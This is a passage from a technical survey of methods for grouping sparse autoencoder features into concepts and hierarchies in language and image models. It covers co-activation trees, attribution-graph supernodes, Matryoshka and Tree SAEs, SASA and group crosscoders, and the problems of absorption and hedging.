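Components show which features belong together but not which are broader. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) use co-activation to arrange features into families, each with a broad parent and narrower children. They trained dictionaries on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts.

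They began with features whose labels predicted their activity well. For each pair, they counted how often both features were active, divided by how often one of them was, and discarded values below 0.1. They then built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the features without forming a loop. Each link points from the feature that is active more often to the other. A family is a feature at the top and everything below it. To find smaller and overlapping families, they removed the parents and rebuilt the tree, for three rounds in all.

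In a good family, the children should fire with the parent but rarely with each other. In the two smaller astronomy dictionaries, children typically fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with each other. In the largest machine-learning dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family with a reliable overall description.

How often a feature is active is an imperfect guide to how broad it is. People write about dogs far more often than about vertebrates, so a dog feature could easily be active more often than a vertebrate feature, and the method would then make "dog" the parent of "vertebrate". This should be less of a problem in abstracts, where broad fields usually appear more often than their subfields.

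Absorption causes a more serious error. In dictionary B, the animal feature never fires on dog text, so it has no link to the dog feature, and "dog" is left out of the animal family. These families can therefore recover a hierarchy only where the parent feature fires alongside its children.

A tree also gives each feature only one parent, so a feature for dogs can't sit under both pets and mammals. The repeated rounds partly get around this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* instead organizes the links between concepts and features as a lattice, in which one item can have several parents.

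O'Neill and colleagues tested whole families by editing search queries, raising or lowering every feature in a family by the same amount. A language model then tried to identify the change from the search results. Editing a family was about as accurate as editing a single feature, but it did better than rewriting the query in words only when the aim was to weaken a concept. The researchers suggest that removing a concept works better when the edit covers all its parts, while adding a general concept doesn't require adding every narrow version of it. For example, someone who wants more results about animals in general doesn't need to strengthen the feature for dachshunds.

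### Grouping features by their effects

Features can have similar effects without being active on the same inputs. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured a feature's effects by adding its direction while Gemma 2 2B generated text. They then passed the text back through the model and recorded which features were active. The effect of feature $i$ is

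$$y_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z],$$

where $z$ is the full list of feature strengths, averaged over the generated text. Two features are similar if their lists of changes are similar.

One feature is active on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January", and strengthening it made the model write the digits of years. Grouping features by effect would put it with number and date features that promote the same continuation, even though it fires on month names.

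The largest measured change for that feature, though, was in a very common feature with no clear meaning. A comparison of effects must therefore give less weight to features that change whenever the text changes. The method also requires a lot of compute. Generating 896 passages of 32 tokens for each of 16,384 features means generating about 470 million tokens, whereas decoder cosine requires no generated text.

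In an earlier experiment on Gemma 1 2B, the same researchers compared this measure with decoder cosine. They started from a wedding feature, repeatedly looked up features with similar effects, and kept the ones that seemed to fit. They also repeated this process using features with similar decoder directions.

| How they found the features | Features |
|---|---|
| Both measures | Wedding, marriage, wife, husband, relationship |
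| Similar effects only | Wedding invitation, bride and groom, ceremony, familial relationships, photography, venue, party, marriage act, romantic, in-laws, newly-wed |
| Similar directions only | Parents, siblings |

Searching by effect led to 16 features, compared with seven for decoder cosine similarity. But this comparison covers only one concept, and the researchers chose the members of each group by eye. The larger group may also not be the better one to edit. Photography and parties often accompany weddings, but ablating features for them to remove weddings could also impair text about cameras or birthday parties.

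#### When a feature has no single effect

A feature's average effect can hide what it does in particular contexts. If ablating a feature raises the score for "Paris" in half of all prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero. Hoang and colleagues therefore calculate the average cosine similarity between the changes in token scores that ablation causes in different prompts. A value near 1 means the feature pushes the output in nearly the same direction each time. A low value can mean that it pushes in two opposite directions, in several directions, or in no consistent pattern.

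Features that carry fixed information, such as a city's country, had less scattered effects than the copying features. Their effects more often varied within a few dimensions, though usually more than one. Hoang and colleagues studied features individually and did not use these measurements to group them, but the results imply that a single average vector is a poor basis for grouping features, especially those that copy or follow rules.

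Such features can still have a large effect as a group. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words, and the model had to find the triggers in a new list and give the right label. The researchers selected the nine features that were active on at least 90% of examples and across nearly all versions of the task. Ablating all nine together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% in one dictionary. Ablating nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 trials.

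They ran this comparison for four tasks and three types of SAE, and the selected features caused a larger drop in all 12 cases. The difference was sometimes small. For copying with a standard SAE, accuracy fell to 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating the random ones. Some features were selected for more than one task, so ablating a group to disrupt one task could disrupt others.

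### Matching the measure to the cause

The right measure depends on why the concept is spread over several features, because some causes make the features fire together and others keep them from firing together.

| Cause | How the features behave | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Clean splitting, such as separate weekdays | Related, but rarely active together | Decoder cosine, or negative Ising couplings on text about the concept |
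| Absorption | The parent is silent where the child is active | Effect on the output that the concept should change |
| Compact capture of a ring or other shape | The same few features are active for every value | Conditional co-activation, or positive Ising couplings |
| Dilution | Overlapping sets of features are active for neighboring values | Conditional co-activation, or Ising couplings of either sign |
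| Spread over several layers | Features in successive layers are active on the same tokens | Correlation of strengths between layers |

Absorption is the hardest case for the measures that take less compute. Co-activation fails because the parent and child are active on different inputs. Decoder cosine may fail too, as it would for the "short" feature, whose direction was not very similar to the one for "starts with S". Ablating that feature did show its role in naming the first letter. But it presumably also affects outputs related to the meaning of "short", so its effects across all possible outputs might not resemble those of the main S feature. The comparison therefore has to be limited to the output that the concept should change, which requires specifying the concept in advance.

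None of these measures solves composition, where one feature combines several concepts. Louvain communities and connected components both put each feature in exactly one group, so neither can put the Einstein feature in separate groups for scientists, Germany and famous people.

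## Grouping features by their role in a computation

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model can go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A feature that represents Texas and a feature that promotes "Texas" as the next word may both be active, so a method that groups features by co-activation could put them together. But strengthening the first should make "Austin" more likely, while strengthening the second should make the model answer "Texas". To separate them, a method has to trace how each one affects the answer.

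*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to edit a classifier by tracing which features influence its output. A person picked out the features that were irrelevant to the task, and ablating them made the classifier generalize better. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether somebody is a doctor or a nurse partly from their gender. The group to remove would include features that detect feminine pronouns. These features belong together because they supply an unwanted cue for this task, but the model would need them for a different task, such as working out who "she" refers to.

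### Attribution graphs and supernodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) represents the computation behind one output on one prompt as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the reconstruction errors. The features come from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but uses the input of an MLP to predict the MLP's output. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The transcoder's features therefore stand in for a step of the computation, so researchers can calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one.

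The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount that each unit of $s$ adds to the input of $t$ on this prompt. Suppose a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin". It adds 2 to that feature's input. If a capital feature adds 1.5 and some other feature subtracts 0.5, the total is 3.

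The contributions add up exactly only because the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. The graph can therefore show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why it moved. An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the model computes the answer this way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by altering features and measuring the effect on later ones. The later features mostly changed as expected from the graph.

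A complete graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. People therefore merge nodes that seem to play the same role into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, one set made by hand includes separate supernodes for Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The features in a "say X" supernode promote X, like the output features that Arad and colleagues described.

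Annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours, and no rule determines whether Dallas and Texas should be one supernode or two. Researchers have since automated this step in several ways.

### Comparing what units respond to and what they promote

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units that respond to the same parts of a prompt and have the same effect on the answer. Their units are neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which are part of the model itself rather than features from a dictionary, although the method would work with features too. On each prompt, every neuron gets two lists of numbers, called its attribution profile:

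- The input attribution is the amount that each token contributed to the neuron's strength, $x_i \cdot \partial m/\partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $m$ is the neuron's strength.
- The output contribution is the amount that the neuron adds to the score of each leading candidate for the next token, $m\, \partial y_j/\partial m$, where $y_j$ is the score of candidate $j$.

The method then turns these lists into groups:

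1. For each pair of neurons on each prompt, compute the cosine similarity $a$ of their input lists and $c$ of their output lists, and replace negative values with zero.
2. Combine the two with the harmonic mean, $\frac{2ac}{a+c}$.
3. Average the result over all prompts on which both neurons are in the graph.
4. Run spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides it into $k$ groups of strongly linked neurons.

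The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$ it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, $c$ is negative, so their combined similarity is zero. Grouping by co-activation would tend to put them together, but ablating both might change very little because their effects would cancel.

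The number of groups, $k$, is still a human choice. With 64 groups on a set of questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues compared their method with $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to the two lists joined end to end:

| | Harmonic mean and spectral clustering | $k$-means |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in group size (lower is more even) | 0.39 | 4.16 |
| Silhouette score, from −1 to 1 (higher means better-separated groups) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
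| Pairs in the same group with opposite effects on every candidate | 0.0% | 10.3% |

The new method is clearly better at separating opposite effects. But a silhouette score of 0.19 is still low, which means many neurons lie near the border between groups. The score also uses the same profiles as the clustering, so it is weak evidence that the groups matter in the model's computation.

Ablation is a better test. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. After ablation of a group labeled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Atlanta is a state capital, and "Oklahoma" could be the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model still seemed to be computing a capital, but with less information about which state. After ablation of a group that promotes the first word of a capital, the model instead answered "Texas",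 with a probability of 93.4%. Ablating most groups does not have such a large effect, since 21 of the 25 groups in this graph changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points.

However, "Austin" remained the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so the group does not contain everything that leads to that answer. If its label is right, the group also merges the city with the state, whereas the hand-made supernodes separate them. Changing the state but not the city would require a larger $k$ or a different grouping.

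The corresponding groups for other states differed in importance. When Arora and colleagues ablated the "Los Angeles California" group on the question about Sacramento, the probability of "Sacramento" was 89.1%, compared with 93–95% after most other ablations. When they ablated "Georgia Savannah" on the question about Atlanta, the probability of "Atlanta" was 5.5%, compared with about 34% after many of the other ablations.

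Absorption is a problem for this method, as it is for co-activation. Step 3 gives two units a similarity of zero if they never appear in the same graph, so the features for "short" and "starts with S" would have no direct link.

### Testing a feature on related prompts

One prompt can leave a feature's role unclear. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt. It might detect the word "is", or it might promote whatever comes next. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) checked this by measuring the activity of each feature in the graph on four or five related prompts written by a language model. On those prompts, the "is" feature was also active on "as" and "the", and it was most active just before the word "capital", so they labeled it "say capital".

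Fixed rules sort features into four roles: responding to one particular content word, responding to several related content words, responding diffusely across the whole prompt, and promoting a word. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. In the Dallas graph, this grouped 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with "Texas" separate from "say Texas" and "Austin" separate from "say Austin".

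To test whether these groups control the answer, the researchers tried swapping one state for another. They suppressed the features for the original city, state or capital, or any combination of these, and strengthened the features for their replacements. An edit succeeded if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new capital's name. They ran similar swaps for three other kinds of question and compared their groups with two controls: random features, matched for the number in each layer, and the most influential features in the graph, matched for total influence.

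| Question | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

This is stronger evidence for groups than Deng and colleagues' comparison of co-activation components with single features, because the controls make it unlikely that the groups succeed just by changing more features or more influential ones. The success rates are somewhat generous, however, because for each pair the researchers tried seven combinations of the three concepts, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. The random control had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8% is the share of swaps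 for which at least one version of the edit worked. A single edit chosen in advance would presumably succeed less often.

Smaller edits sometimes worked better. The success rate was 14 to 33 percentage points higher when the edit used only the features for the intermediate step and the answer (the state and its capital, in the Dallas example) than when it also used the features for the starting point.

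For three of the four kinds of question, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled groups did, but they hardly ever produced the intended new answer. A fall in the probability of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence on its own that a group represents Texas, and getting the intended new answer is stronger evidence.

Birardi and Paulo could compare their automatically found groups with human-made ones on swaps from each of the other 49 states to Texas. The automatic groups worked for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38, which is nearly a tie. The human annotators had grouped only 21 features from the Dallas graph, so most of the 458 automatically grouped features may add little to this edit. The automatic method saves hours of work, but there is no clear evidence that it finds a better group.

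### Grouping by a language model

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do all of the grouping. The model first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features.

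The instructions require separate groups for "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas" features. Someone trying to make the model less likely to say "Texas" might ablate the first two groups, but ablating the third would make that output more likely.

The researchers tried the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half involving other countries. The method found a group for the state or country in 97 questions. In two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph had none. Silencing these groups lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling their strength raised it.

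Another test compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, 67% for human-made groups and 22% for random ones.

But a group can score highly on this test even if its features don't share a role. Groups from addition problems scored 87%, even though only 12 of their 1,885 names referred to a step in the arithmetic. Most referred to digits, symbols or the output of a number. Earlier research found that language models add by combining an exact calculation on single digits with a rough estimate of the total, but neither process was visible in the groups. In effect, the method uses the graph to select features and then groups them by their labels, without using their layers,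 positions in the prompt or edges to other features.

Patel and colleagues also applied their method to neurons, using the same tracing code as Arora and colleagues. The method grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of neurons. In one example, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues included over three times as many neurons as features per graph, so some of the difference may come from less influential neurons. Still, the results suggest that people may find supernodes made of neurons harder to interpret than those made of features.

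### Context and suppressors

A graph can also reveal features that affect a concept without being active on the words for it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", they chose five concept features, active on the words "baseball bat", and five context features, active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". They then multiplied the strengths of the features in one or both sets by −15, which pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction, and generated 48 images for each edit.

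| Features suppressed | Object kept its shape but lost its identity | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the concept features often turned the bat into something similar, such as a ball, while suppressing the context features usually left a plain wooden stick. When both were suppressed, only 2.1% of images contained a recognizable object. Ranking features by their activity on the words "baseball bat" would have found only the concept features. The right group to edit therefore depends on whether the goal is to remove the object or only its connection with baseball.

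Replacing one concept with another may require an edit to something that holds the new one back. Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses features for cats. They tried three edits on prompts about dogs, with 36 images for each:

- Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 images but produced a cat in only one.
- Reversing the feature that suppresses cats never produced a cat.
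- Doing both, at lower strengths, produced a cat in 36.1% of images.

These edits used different strengths, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of adding the suppressor. Still, lower strength alone is unlikely to explain the increase from one cat to 13. Editing the suppressor seems to help, although nearly two-thirds of the images still had no cat.

The most useful test for choosing a group used objects that the model tends to make red even when the prompt asks for another color, such as a stop sign that should be white. Every group had four features, one for red and three companions. The methods differed in how they chose the companions, and one annotator judged 240 images per method without knowing which method had produced them.

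| How they chose the companions | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No companions, red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Without any edit, 36.2% of images had the requested color. The graph's lead over co-activation on color is not statistically significant, and its main advantage is that it destroyed fewer objects. Of the roughly 33 objects it did destroy, 30 came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry, where it destroyed the object in every image. Mazur and colleagues suggest that being red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable, so removing its associations with red removes the strawberry too.

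On two other image generators, editing the features chosen with the graph again produced the requested color more often than editing the co-activation group and destroyed fewer objects, as judged by a vision-language model. This is fairly good evidence that tracing can improve specificity when the number of features is fixed. However, the main comparison used only one edit strength, and a weaker edit to the co-activation group might have spared more objects.

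### A role on one family of prompts

All these groups describe what features do on particular prompts, and the same features may do something else on others. In the Dallas graph, Patel and colleagues found a feature that is active on "capital" in texts about loans and raising money. Ablating every feature for "capital" to change the answer might also damage the model's writing about finance. Their method is meant to put such alternate meanings in a separate group, but it can do so only if the feature's description mentions them.

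Birardi and Paulo acknowledge this limit, treating a feature as having one meaning within a family of prompts even if it has several across the dictionary. A group of Texas features found using questions about capitals may therefore work well for changing those answers but not for editing "Texas" in general. It could lack features that matter in a recipe for Texas barbecue and include some that mean something different there.

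A feature's role can also depend on when it acts. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed the cat features during the first two steps of generating an image, the cat disappeared in 72.2% of cases. The same edit during the last two steps never removed it, because by then the model relied mostly on the partly formed image rather than the text.

Some features may matter mainly because they direct the model's attention, and graphs with fixed attention patterns cannot show this. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model completing the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" seemed to have almost no influence on the answer, and they suspect it acted through the attention patterns. A supernode can omit features like these even on the prompt that produced the graph.

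Varying the prompts helps with the first of these problems. Birardi and Paulo suggest adding near misses, which are prompts that differ from the original in one respect that the model might confuse. For Texas, these could ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, or for the capital of a neighboring state. The set should also include ordinary text about Texas that doesn't ask for a capital. Features that keep the same role throughout are better candidates for editing "Texas" than features that matter only when the question asks for a capital, which belong in an edit to that answer.

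## Training a dictionary so that groups or levels are built in

Grouping features after training is limited to the features the dictionary already has. If training has replaced "animal" with separate dog and bird features, or merged two concepts into one direction, no similarity measure can undo that. Several newer designs instead change the training so that the dictionary keeps broad features, groups related directions from the start, or activates the same features for similar inputs.

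### Nested levels

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first $m$ features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add up the reconstruction errors of all these prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert h - \Big(\sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i + b\Big)\Big\rVert^2,$$

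where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of prefix sizes. A limit on active features keeps the strengths sparse, and a small extra term keeps features from becoming permanently inactive. The early features take part in every prefix, so they have to be useful on many inputs. The later ones only have to add detail.

The animal example shows why a broad feature stays whole. Dictionary A's animal feature is active on all the text, while dictionary B's is active only on text about animals in general. If the animal feature comes first in both, and the two prefixes are that feature alone and all three features, both dictionaries rebuild everything exactly with the full set. With the animal feature alone, A has a squared error of 1 on text about dogs or birds, and B has an error of 2 because its animal feature is inactive there. This text is 80% of the total, so the average error is 0.8 for A and 1.6 for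 B. A therefore has the lower nested loss, although B had the lower ordinary loss. If each level also has a penalty on the sum of feature strengths, A still has the lower loss as long as the penalty weight is below about 0.63.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which a child feature occurred only with its parent. The ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent feature stayed active alongside its children. In ordinary SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, the feature for female words was active on the name "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 features but not in one of 1,000. A nested dictionary must reconstruct the model's activations well at both sizes, so training penalizes it more for losing the broad feature.

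In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained each type of SAE five times on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, using different random seeds. The average absorption rate for first letters was 19.1% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 3.6% for a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions were only slightly worse. The team replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result of setting the activation to zero, the BatchTopK SAE scored 0.962 and the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.960.

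The benefit of Matryoshka SAEs may depend on the model and settings. Dalili and Mahdavi tested ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on GPT-2 small and found that BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full absorption for first letters. For ten families of concepts, such as colors and countries, the Matryoshka SAE did somewhat better, with mean absorption of 46.4% compared with 55.2% for BatchTopK.

Nesting produces broad and narrow levels but does not specify which narrow features belong to which broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that the same useful features will recur in another training run or at another sparsity level. A group found in one Matryoshka dictionary may therefore have no exact counterpart in another.

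### Mixed concepts in narrow dictionaries

In the animal example, a prefix of one has an average error of 0.8 with a pure animal feature, but 0.46 with a feature that mixes in some dog and some bird, in a direction proportional to $(1, 0.43, 0.43)$. Ablating this mixed feature on dog text would remove the animal part, but it would also reduce the dog part from 1 to 0.55 and push the bird part from 0 to −0.45. The larger prefixes also influence the feature during training, so the mixing may be weaker than this.

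When a dictionary has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, the reconstruction error is lower if one feature represents a mixture of them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a single feature on data with a parent concept, present in 25% of inputs, and a child concept, present in a fifth of those. The learned feature's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent the mixing, because the child occurs only with the parent, so including it does not make the feature active more often.

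The feature also mixed the two concepts when they didn't form a hierarchy but tended to occur together, although a strong enough penalty could prevent this. When they tended to occur apart, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference. The feature represented one concept cleanly only when the two were independent.

Making a dictionary narrower therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so they are especially prone to hedging. To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved toward the new ones, minus the movement expected toward random directions. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's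 direction should change as it lost that part.

In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, and it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. The first level of the Matryoshka SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained had only 2,048 features. Chanin and colleagues suggest weighting the levels differently in the loss to balance hedging against absorption, which improved the features but did not eliminate either problem.

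An absorption score would not detect hedging, because the broad feature is active on all the right inputs and only its direction is wrong. A low absorption rate is therefore weak evidence that editing the broad feature would have no side effects.

### Children that depend on a parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the links between levels into the dictionary. Each feature below the top level may have a parent in a higher level, and can be active only when that parent is active:

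$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^* > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $z_p^*$ is the parent's final strength. If "dog" is a child of "animal", the dog feature can't replace the animal feature completely, as it did in dictionary B. The parent could still be very weak, because the gate only requires a strength above zero. To discourage this, the training also uses a nested loss, in which the parents must rebuild as much as they can before the children add detail.

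Two features can be active together without being parent and child. In one trained dictionary, a parent feature was active on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". Another feature, active only when the time feature was, responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature happened to be weakly active on those words. A third feature had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it would have counted as the parent of many unrelated features.

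Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe for the child's concept, take its direction $d_c^*$, and compute

$$\min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the child's and parent's decoder directions. The score is high only if both contribute to the concept. Suppose the direction for dog text is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. In dictionary A, the animal and dog features both have a similarity of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. In dictionary B the score is 0.71 too, but the animal feature is never active on dogs, so the pair fails the first condition. Neither condition is enough alone.

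The links can change during training. A child feature assigned to a rarely active parent gets few chances to learn, so when a child has been inactive for ten million tokens, the algorithm may move it to a parent whose inputs still have large reconstruction errors. Even so, Cao and colleagues report more permanently inactive features than in other SAEs, and some of the learned links fail the second condition.

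In GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 24,576 features, Tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding absorption and splitting, slightly worse at avoiding composition, and better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs at reconstruction. They also had more parent-child pairs that satisfied both conditions, partly because they were designed around those conditions. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases.

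Hedging remains a concern because the top level of the four-level version had only 1,536 features. Each feature can also have only one parent, as in O'Neill and colleagues' trees.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents another hierarchical design, which uses matching pursuit. It selects the feature that best matches an activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, this design had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE. Evidently, good reconstruction and a step-by-step encoder are not enough to keep broad features whole.

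### Selecting whole groups

Levels help when a concept has broader and narrower versions, but representing the weekdays as a ring takes several directions at the same level. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAE, or SASA, divides its features into groups of $r$ directions. For group $k$, the encoder computes a list of $r$ strengths, $p_k = E_k h$. The SAE then keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norms $\lVert p_k\rVert$ and sets the others to zero.

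Within an active group, the strengths can be negative and using another direction costs nothing extra. The group for weekdays can therefore use two directions to reach any point on the ring, without dozens of directions that each cover a small arc. The training objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \lVert h_j - \hat h_j\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k\rVert_*,$$

where $D_k$ contains the group's decoder directions and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how much the group uses one independent direction. The penalty shrinks directions that contribute little, so a group can start with six and end up using two.

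Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for one concept that fills a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, the best solution puts everything in one group if one group is active at a time, $r$ is at least $d$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below $t^2/d$. For a ring of radius 1, that limit is 0.5. Real activations contain many concepts at once, and the proof doesn't show that the encoder will then choose the right groups.

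The penalty also only partly adjusts how many directions each group uses. On artificial data, it reduced the effective number for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, when one would have been enough. Groups for eight-dimensional concepts still used 7.9.

In GPT-2 small, each SASA group had six directions and 20 groups were active per token, so each token had 120 active strengths, the same number as in the ordinary SAEs.

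| | SASA | Best of the other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-model loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result is the fairest evidence of reduced absorption, because that test scores individual directions in every SAE. The family result compares a whole SASA group with single features of the other SAEs, so part of the improvement comes from using a larger unit. In the test of identifying family members, every SAE could use up to six directions, and SASA still did much better. SASA's reconstruction was slightly worse, and its groups were harder for a language model to describe.

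With two directions per group instead of six, mean absorption for concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's 46.4%. But larger groups can combine concepts that need to be edited separately. One group of six directions represented days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. Ablating the whole group to remove weekdays would also affect the other three, so someone would still have to find the part of the group to edit.

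### Families related by a symmetry

Some features differ only by a change that a person can make to the input, such as rotating an image. For example, one feature responds to a curve that opens upward, and another responds to the same curve opening left. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, uses this relationship to find families of related features in InceptionV1, an image classifier.

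A group crosscoder receives the activation for one image patch and has to predict the activations for 32 versions of it, made by rotating and flipping the image. If $x_0$ is the original activation and $x$ joins the activations for all 32 versions, its loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x(x_0)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(x_0)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

Each decoder direction $d_i$ therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating the image rearranges these blocks. To compare two features, Gorton applies every rotation and flip to one of them and takes the highest cosine similarity. Two curve features can then match closely even if their original directions are quite different.

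The blocks also show a feature's own symmetry. A line looks the same after half a turn, so a line feature's blocks match every half turn, while a curve feature's blocks match only after a full turn.

When Gorton plotted the features, they formed clearer families than those of a standard SAE, including one for corners and small indentations. However, the standard SAE's plot used ordinary cosine similarity, so the clearer families may come partly from a better way of comparing features rather than from the training. Gorton judged the plots by eye and gave no absorption score or reconstruction comparison. The method also needs a known set of changes to the input, such as rotations of a picture. No similar operation turns every sentence about dogs into one about animals.

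### Consistent features across inputs

An ordinary sparsity penalty treats each input separately, so it doesn't matter if the animal feature represents "animal" on one text and the dog feature represents it on the next. Jin and colleagues add a penalty across a whole batch of inputs:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert\big).$$

Here $Z_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s strengths over the batch, $\lVert Z_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $N$ is the number of features. Feature $j(i)$ has the decoder direction most similar to feature $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, with negative values set to zero.

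Suppose a batch has 80 texts about animals in general and 20 about dogs. If the animal feature is active on all of them and the dog feature adds only what is particular to dogs, the two norms are $\sqrt{100}$ and $\sqrt{20}$, which sum to 14.5. If the dog feature absorbs the animal part, the norms are $\sqrt{80}$ and $\sqrt{40}$, which sum to 15.3. The usual sum of strengths is instead lower with absorption (108) than without it (120), so minimizing it encourages absorption.

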